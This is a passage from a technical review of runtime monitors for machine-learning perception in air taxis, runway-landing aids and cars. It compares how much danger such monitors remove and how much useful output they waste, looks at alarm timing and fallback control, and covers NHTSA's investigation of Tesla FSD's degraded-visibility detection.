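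The size of the improvement depends on the choice of flights. If the air taxi had rarely left its limits, the ODD monitor would have had few bad images to remove, and the average would hardly have changed. Torens and colleagues also do not report how many images the monitor removed or how many correct detections were lost with them, so the improvement cannot be weighed against those losses.

On the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, well within every limit of the ODD, so the ODD monitor had no violation to report. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. Edge content was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups completely.

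This is the clearest benefit of the second monitor in the study, but the evidence comes from one flight with one artificial defect. The researchers also compared flights with each other and did not test a threshold chosen in advance from the training data. The monitor added warnings to a video that a person on the ground was watching, and it was not connected to the autopilot.

### Three numbers for benefit and cost

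To decide whether a monitor is worth having, a developer needs to count the errors it prevents and the good outputs it wastes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. They assign a safety value *S* to everything that follows from one output of the network, and a mission value *M* for the progress the system makes. Let the subscript *f* stand for the network alone, *fm* for the network with its monitor, and * for a perfect network. Averaged over all situations,

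safety gain = average of (*S*_fm − *S*_f)

residual hazard = average of (*S*_* − *S*_fm)

availability cost = average of (*M*_f − *M*_fm)

*Safety gain* is the danger the monitor removes, and *residual hazard* is the danger that remains. Together they equal the danger of the network without a monitor. *Availability cost* is the useful work lost because of the monitor.

Future consequences are hard to calculate, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the runway study from 2026, treats each of *n* test images separately:

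safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / *n*

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / *n*

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / *n*

### Three monitors in a row

The runway study arranges its monitors in series, so an image has to pass all of them:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted landing cone.
2. The OOD monitor computes the same four image properties as the air-taxi system and rejects extreme values.
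3. The network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, looks for the runway.
4. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's internal values for each detection in the manner of Outside-the-Box, with boxes fitted only to correct detections.

The first two monitors run before the network because they don't need its output. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all from the 64% of the dataset's training images that lay inside the ODD. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, and these included images from outside the ODD. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't closely match it.

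The last column of this table is calculated from the other figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
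| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Without monitors, the network made errors on 20.2% of the images. With all three monitors, errors on 10.5% of the images got through, but the monitors rejected a further 31.1% of images that the network had handled correctly. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

Errors halved mostly because fewer images were used. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of all images and caught errors on 9.7%. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The error rate on the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone reduced it to 18.1%, with about a fifth of the loss of availability.

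The monitors' separate safety gains nearly add up to their combined gain, which shows that they seldom catch the same errors. The researchers take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but unrelated random alarms would add up in much the same way. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the three together would have a safety gain of 10.2%, close to the measured 9.7%. The result therefore doesn't show that each monitor is good at recognising a particular kind of error.

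The ODD monitor performed poorly largely because leaving the landing cone hardly affected the network, which was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside. But an aircraft outside its ODD has no approval to rely on the network, even if the output is correct. Guerin and colleagues originally defined their averages over situations inside the ODD, which would exclude the images outside the cone. The 15.9% is then mostly a result of following the specification, and reducing it would require revising the specification after more testing, rather than changing the monitor.

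### Fog and frosted glass

In a second experiment, the researchers digitally added five kinds of damage to the test images at three strengths. The position data did not change, so the ODD monitor could not react and they left it out. Some of the results for the OOD monitor were:

| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught, as a share of all images | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 4.1% | 19.1% |
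| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 40.0% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 78.6% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 94.7% |
| Light frosted blur | 27.2% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 19.4% |
| Strong frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.4% | 71.7% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 100% |

In the strongest fog, the network made errors on 29.3% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of all images. It therefore caught nearly all the errors, but it also rejected about 94% of the images that the network had handled correctly. The researchers consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. How rare they are depends on the airport, and a landing aid that stops working in strong fog is of little use where such fog is common.

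Medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is the more dangerous case. The network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%. It rejected about as many images with frosted blur as original ones, but it rejected every image with medium defocus blur. Frosted blur mainly displaces neighbouring pixels, which may leave enough edges for the four properties to look normal. The same edge measure had perfectly distinguished images from the taped lens in the air-taxi test, so detecting one kind of blur does not show that a monitor will detect another.

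The OMS monitor did not fill this gap. On images with medium frosted blur, it caught errors on 6.2% by itself, and the two monitors together caught errors on 11.2%, leaving errors on 27.5% undetected.

### What a weather classifier would have changed

The runway ODD permits only clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. The dataset has no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only position and attitude. An image with heavy fog was therefore outside the written ODD but would have passed the ODD monitor, and only the OOD monitor could have flagged it.

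A perfect weather classifier would have rejected every foggy image. This would have changed little in strong fog, where the OOD monitor already rejected 94.7% of images. In light fog, it would have removed the errors that the OOD monitor missed, which affected 15.3% of images, but it would also have rejected every correct output, raising the availability cost from 31.1% to 75.8%. Whether rejecting those correct outputs is wasteful again depends on the specification. The network made only slightly more errors in light fog than in clear air, so a developer might collect evidence for permitting operation in light fog. The ODD would then need a visibility limit in metres, and the classifier would have to measure visibility instead of detecting fog.

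The classifier would not have reduced the number of correct outputs lost on clear images, because the OOD monitor would still reject the same ones. A developer could try to loosen the OOD monitor's limits once another component handles fog, but those limits also catch noise and defocus. A classifier trained only on weather would probably not recognise frosted blur. To do so, it would need an output for a dirty or damaged lens, like the "camera blindness" head in the patent application described earlier.

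Knowing the reason for a rejection may be more useful than the change in these numbers. The crew can fly to another airport if there is fog, or could switch to a second camera if the lens is dirty, but low edge content alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When one false alarm ends the trip

Counting images separately can hide much of a monitor's availability cost. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that checked image contrast and looked for detection boxes that appeared suddenly. Counted per image, the availability cost was only 6.5%. They then ran simulated drives in which the car braked at the first alarm and stayed stopped. In 53 runs with different image faults, the monitor prevented half of the accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

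The difference arises because each run had 220 frames, and any of them could raise a false alarm. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. A car that only slowed down, or waited for several alarms before reacting, would lose less. A landing aircraft could ignore one rejected image and use the next, so the 31.1% in the runway study does not mean that 31.1% of landings would fail. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, which means running the same scenarios with and without the monitor.

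A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another of Guerin and colleagues' examples, a monitor checks possible landing zones for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects the only safe zone, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was sometimes negative for this reason.

### Which monitor is easier to certify?

EASA's guidance calls for both kinds of check, so aviation developers cannot simply pick the monitor with the best performance figures. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes supervision of the environmental conditions as mandatory. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

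Rules on measured quantities are the easiest to defend. An engineer can trace "height between 20 m and 50 m" to a written requirement, read the few lines of code that enforce it, and test the code just above and below each limit. The uncertainty comes from sensor error, which engineers know how to bound. If the measured height is never wrong by more than 3 m, a monitor that accepts only readings between 23 m and 47 m gives up a fifth of the permitted range but guarantees that the true height is within the limits.

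A learned score has no such chain of reasoning. The edge-content calculation is simple enough to verify line by line, but its cut-off comes from the training images, not from a requirement about the world. A correctly programmed monitor can still accept medium frosted blur. Evidence that the monitor works has to come from tests on samples, and a different dataset would change the cut-off. Retraining the network also changes the internal values that an OMS monitor checks.

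A learned weather classifier falls between the two kinds of monitor. Its final rule, "no fog", is as readable as the height limit, but the value it checks comes from another neural network. That network needs its own training data, tests and list of conditions in which it works. It may also fail together with the runway detector, because both depend on the same camera. However, a developer can compare the classifier's output with a visibility sensor and report how often it missed fog. An OOD score can't be checked this way, because no instrument measures how unusual an image is.

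Where possible, the simplest solution is to use a direct measurement instead of the classifier. Many airports measure visibility beside the runway and could send the reading to the aircraft, although fog can be patchy, so the reading may not match the view from 3 nautical miles away.

Adding a measured condition also creates work before approval. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that EASA expects developers to show that their evidence covers the whole ODD without critical gaps. If each of the six position and attitude parameters in the runway study has ten steps, there are a million combinations. Permitting a range of visibilities, also in ten steps, would raise the number to ten million.

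Some researchers are trying to make learned monitors easier to inspect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) splits the internal features of a runway network into 512 components. It classes a component as content if it behaved the same way across images from two simulators and two satellite sources, and as style otherwise. The paper's monitor accepts an image only if the network has detected enough of the features that matter for the task. The monitor uses 34 components, 78% of them content, and had an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set derived from runway images. An engineer can look at what each of the 34 responds to, which is impossible with hundreds of unnamed values, but the threshold still depends on test data.

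## How early must a domain exit be noticed, and what happens when it is not?

A monitor that classifies each camera image separately raises too many false alarms to be useful in a moving car. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 18 false alarms a minute. The obvious remedy is to react only after ten alarms in a row. This delays the reaction by a third of a second, in which a car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 10 m.

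Whether the car can afford those 10 m depends on how far ahead its network still detects obstacles. To stop behind a broken-down car, it needs the distance

*v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*²/(2*b*)

where *v* is its speed, *t*₁ the monitor's delay, *t*₂ the driver's reaction time and *b* the braking rate. At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s² (both assumed), the car needs 45 m for the reaction and 75 m for the braking, 120 m in all. If fog has cut the network's range to 130 m, the monitor may take a third of a second. If the range has fallen below 120 m, even an instant alarm comes too late. A visibility limit in an ODD therefore has to lie above the distance the car needs, by at least as much as visibility can fall while the monitor is still making up its count.

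### Ten alarms from one cause

False alarms tend to persist from one frame to the next. If they were independent and occurred in 1% of frames, ten in a row would happen about once every 100 billion years. Suppose instead that 1% of frames give a false alarm, but that after each one the next frame has a 90% chance of giving another. The false alarms then come in about 1.8 runs per minute, and 39% of these runs last ten frames or more, so the ten-frame rule would raise a false alarm about every 86 seconds. To reduce that to one an hour, the rule would have to require 46 alarms in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds.

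The rule also delays true alarms by more than ten frames if the monitor sometimes misses the fog. With a recall of 95% per frame and independent misses, it takes 13 frames on average to get ten alarms in a row. With a recall of 80%, as might happen in thin fog, it takes 42 frames, or 42 m. Requiring only eight alarms in the last ten frames would shorten the delay. At 80% recall, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the first ten foggy frames give an alarm, but only an 11% chance that all ten do.

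Multiplying probabilities goes wrong for the same reason. Groß and colleagues measured by how much on their traffic-sign series. Their recogniser votes over all images of a sign so far, and an uncertainty wrapper gives each image a value for the chance of an error. If errors were independent, a developer could multiply these values. Two images with a 10% chance of error each would give 1%, and ten would give one in ten billion. The researchers compared this with other ways of estimating the chance that the vote is wrong:

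| Estimate for the vote | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all values | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Smallest value | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Largest value | 0.0588 | under 0.000001 |
| Decision tree with features of the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainty estimates for individual images gave a respectable Brier score, but it was by far the most overconfident method. Taking the largest estimate is safe but overly cautious, because one bad image raises the estimate for the whole series.

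The decision tree in the last row uses the weather and image conditions and four facts about the series: the share of outputs that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the sum of the certainties of the agreeing outputs. Using only the first and last of these four facts gave the same score. In 66% of cases, the tree's estimated chance of error was 0.72%, its lowest value, compared with the recogniser's error rate of 7.89% on single images. The 0.72% estimate has a stated confidence of 99.9%, but this again treats similar images as independent cases.

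A domain monitor could use similar features, such as the share of recent frames labelled "rain" and the number of times the label has changed. The wrapper clears its memory when the car approaches a new sign, but weather has no such natural starting point, so the monitor would have to discard old frames after a fixed time.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can also add up how unusual each frame is, instead of counting alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, developed such a method at Vanderbilt University. One version works as follows:

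1. A second network trains on the same images as the perception network and learns to map them close to a fixed centre. The squared distance from this centre measures how strange an image is.
2. The developers compute this distance for 2,040 normal images held back from training.
3. For each new frame, the monitor computes *p*, the share of the held-back images that are at least as strange. If 20 of them are, *p* is about 0.01.
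4. It combines the *p*-values of the last *N* frames, for example ten, into one number:

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ (*ε* · *p*ᵢ^(*ε*−1)) d*ε*

5. It raises an alarm when the logarithm of *M* exceeds a threshold, such as 14.

The number *M* becomes large only if many of the *p*-values are small. If all ten are 0.5, *M* is about 0.2. If one of them drops to 0.01, perhaps because of a reflection, *M* rises only to 0.4. If all ten are 0.01, *M* is about 180 million and its logarithm, 19, exceeds the alarm threshold, even though no single frame is extreme. If all ten are 0.02, the logarithm is 13.9, just below the threshold.

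If the *p*-values are independent, *M* has a known false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the *p*-values of neighbouring frames are not independent, so the threshold has to be set through trials. They chose the window length by measuring how strongly the strangeness of one frame correlates with that of later frames. In their driving simulation at 20 frames a second, the correlation fell below 0.1 after nine frames.

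The other version measures strangeness by reconstruction error. It creates several slightly different reconstructions of each frame, computes *M* from those, and keeps a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log *M*ₜ − *δ*)

One tested setting uses *δ* = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156. If log *M* stays at 19, each frame adds 13 to the running total, and the alarm triggers after about 12 frames. The total falls whenever log *M* is below 6. The reconstructions all come from one image, so they make the measurement less noisy but add no new information about the scene.

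The main test used an emergency-braking system in the CARLA simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car about 100 m ahead, and a controller braked from an initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h. The network had trained only on light rain (settings 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100). In one run, the rain passed 20 after two seconds, the distance error grew to almost 9 m, and the car crashed. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs with gradually increasing rain, which exceeded the training range in 92 of them.

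Both versions also have a variant that gives more weight to the parts of the image that influence the perception network's output. The ranges below cover several window lengths and thresholds:

| Version | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay | Typical computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 0–2 | 0.6–0.9 s | 2 ms |
| Distance from centre, weighted | 0–2 | 0.7–0.9 s | 4 ms |
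| Reconstruction | 0–2 | 0.9–1.0 s | 15–65 ms |
| Reconstruction, weighted | 0–1 | 1.1–1.2 s | 20–71 ms |

All of these settings detected heavy rain in each of the 92 runs. With a ten-frame window, raising the threshold from 12 to 14 removed the only false alarm but lengthened the average delay from 14 to 18 frames.

The weighted variants react later because rain just above the training limit hardly affects the estimated distance. Cai and Koutsoukos regard this as an advantage, since the alarm then follows the network's errors more closely. The extra delay would be a fault in a monitor that checks for exits from a written ODD with a rain limit of 20.

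The low number of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 108 normal runs, typically about seven seconds long, add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. Even no false alarms in that time would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14 an hour. The researchers had also searched for thresholds that would keep false alarms and delay low, apparently on the same runs. They stopped each simulation at the first alarm, so the test does not show whether the alarm came early enough to prevent a crash.

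In a test on real recordings from Ford vehicles, the monitor gave no false alarms in 50 normal sequences. These showed motorways and bridges under cloud, while the other sequences showed residential streets in sunshine, so the monitor may have reacted to the surroundings as well as the light. The delay was again 10 to 16 frames, but because these cameras recorded only seven frames a second, it lasted 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels up to 69 m in that time.

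### What a car's computer can manage

A monitor that must check every frame at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each, and it shares the computer with the perception network. The times in the table come from a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. The slowest reconstruction setting took 65 milliseconds, or 71 with weighting, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in that test. Comparing one frame pixel by pixel with all 8,160 training images took about two seconds.

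A slow monitor can skip frames if the condition it checks changes gradually. Rain seldom starts between one frame and the next, so checking the weather twice a second may be enough. A check for blinded cameras has to be fast, because glare can blind a car's camera within a single frame as the car leaves a tunnel. Specialised networks can be fast enough, and NVIDIA's ClearSightNet takes about one millisecond per frame. The large vision-language model LLaVA needed 27 seconds to answer questions about the weather, during which a car at 30 m/s would travel 810 m.

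### A way out that is ready before the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the machine can do something safe at that moment. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its camera becomes unreliable may come down on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore design the monitor and the controller together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

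The design starts with an error bound, beyond which the perception network's output counts as unreliable. In the main experiment, a network uses camera images to estimate the position and heading of a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The bound is an error of 1.3 m in the distance from the centreline and 7° in the heading. The controller leaves enough margin to the runway edge to tolerate errors within the bound. Widening the bound triggers the fallback less often but makes normal driving more cautious.

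The controller also needs a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without its camera. For the aircraft this means standing still, and for the drone it might mean having landed beside the road. At every step, the controller computes a plan to continue the task and a backup plan. The backup plan leads into the recovery set within a fixed number of steps and uses only measurements that do not depend on the camera network, such as speed.

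Both plans must begin with the same step. If the monitor raises an alarm right after that step, the machine has already started a workable escape and can continue it, so it never has to plan one from a position it can no longer measure.

Two drone simulations show the effect of planning a fallback before a failure. In the first, the camera fails while the drone is landing. The controller with a fallback plan breaks off the landing and climbs away, while an ordinary controller crashes. In the second, the drone has to cross a road where it must not land. The controller with a fallback plan slows down before the road and crosses only after finding a path from which the drone can reach the far side without its camera. A controller that looks for a landing place only after the failure comes down on the road. Both simulations used a monitor that was perfect by construction, so they test only the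 planning.

For the aircraft, the trigger is a real OOD score based on reconstruction error. The developers first run the system in varied weather with access to the true position and record the score at the first moment the network exceeds the error bound. Each run contributes at most one score, which avoids the problem of dependent frames. Suppose they have 49 such scores and accept a 10% risk. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current score is above the fifth lowest of the 49. If the next fault comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 50. The formal limit on the chance of missing it is

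*δ* + 1/(*n* + 1)

where *δ* is the accepted risk and *n* the number of recorded faults. Here it comes to 12%. A poor score does not invalidate this limit, but it causes more false alarms.

After training the perception network on 40,000 images of clear mornings, Sinha and colleagues added rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the trigger with 100 runs and tested it with 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every risk level they tried, and false alarms remained close to zero down to a total risk of 5%. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway.

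A 10% chance of missing a fault would be far too high for passengers, and lowering it requires many recorded failures. Developers need more than 19 runs in which the network failed for a total risk of 5%, and more than 999 for 0.1%. The limit on the risk holds only if the mix of weather in service matches the mix in the calibration runs. If it differs, the limit grows by an amount that nobody can calculate without further assumptions.

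The method does not let the machine return to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the trip. That may be tolerable for an aircraft on an empty runway. On a motorway in fog, a car that brakes to a standstill in its lane may be hit from behind. Its recovery set would have to be the hard shoulder or a lay-by, and the controller would have to keep the car within reach of one. A driver-assistance system has no such plan and relies on the driver to take over, so its warning has to leave the driver enough time to act.

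### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving* (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The driver must pay attention and intervene when necessary. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection" function when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report. The function, which must rely on the same cameras, is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs them and to warn the driver.

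The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four Tesla crashes with FSD engaged. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury (CarComplaints.com, *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). NHTSA set out to assess how well FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla's software updates had changed. In November it sent Tesla a first set of questions in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), which describes the conditions at issue as relatively common.

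On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are involved. This figure counts vehicles equipped with FSD, not vehicles with a demonstrated fault. The document describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

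NHTSA writes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. But from this it concludes only that the data "raise concerns" that the function fails. According to the Reuters report, the agency had identified nine incidents that may be connected with the problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more. Later reports give one injury crash instead of two.

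Tesla's answers to the first inquiry revealed further crashes in similar conditions. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's statement that in each of these crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The quoted passage distinguishes two faults, failing to detect the degraded state and failing to warn the driver in time. These need different remedies, because better recognition of glare would not help if the car then waited too long to show the warning. The passage gives no figure for "immediately before", but at 30 m/s a warning one second before impact leaves only 30 m, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would not brake before the impact.

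Tesla has since updated the function. By its own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This figure is too weak to support any grade, although Jalopnik calls it a failing one. The update would not necessarily have prevented the three crashes, and nine cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of difficult situations, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA plans to examine when Tesla released the update, how many cars have it, and whether it improves detection and leads to earlier warnings.

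On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a second set of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), about FSD's potential failure to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". The remaining details come from news reports. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Electrek, reports 24 requests, a deadline of 12 August, and fines of up to $27,874 for each day of delay. One request concerns the warning for degraded visibility, which Tesla changed from red to yellow and made silent in 2024. If drivers overlook the new warning more often, the same detection would protect them less.

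Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The Chinese article suggests that Tesla may have known that removing radar was risky. Playtech's Romanian report *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the document is not public and that its title proves nothing, since it could be literal or ironic. It is unclear whether Tesla met the August deadline or whether NHTSA has since reached a decision.

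### How often did it work?

If the function warns a driver in time and the driver slows down, there is no crash and so no crash report. The nine incidents therefore provide very little evidence of the share of cases in which the function failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars using FSD encountered seriously impaired visibility a million times. The function might have missed 1,000 of these encounters, and 0.9% of the misses might have ended in a crash. Or it might have missed 500,000, with alert drivers preventing nearly every crash, so that 0.0018% of the misses ended in one. Both scenarios produce nine crashes, but the miss rate is 0.1% in the first and 50% in the second.

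The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The reports also do not show whether an earlier warning would have prevented a particular crash, since some drivers might not have reacted to it. They contain no false alarms, because a needless warning on a clear road does not lead to a crash report.
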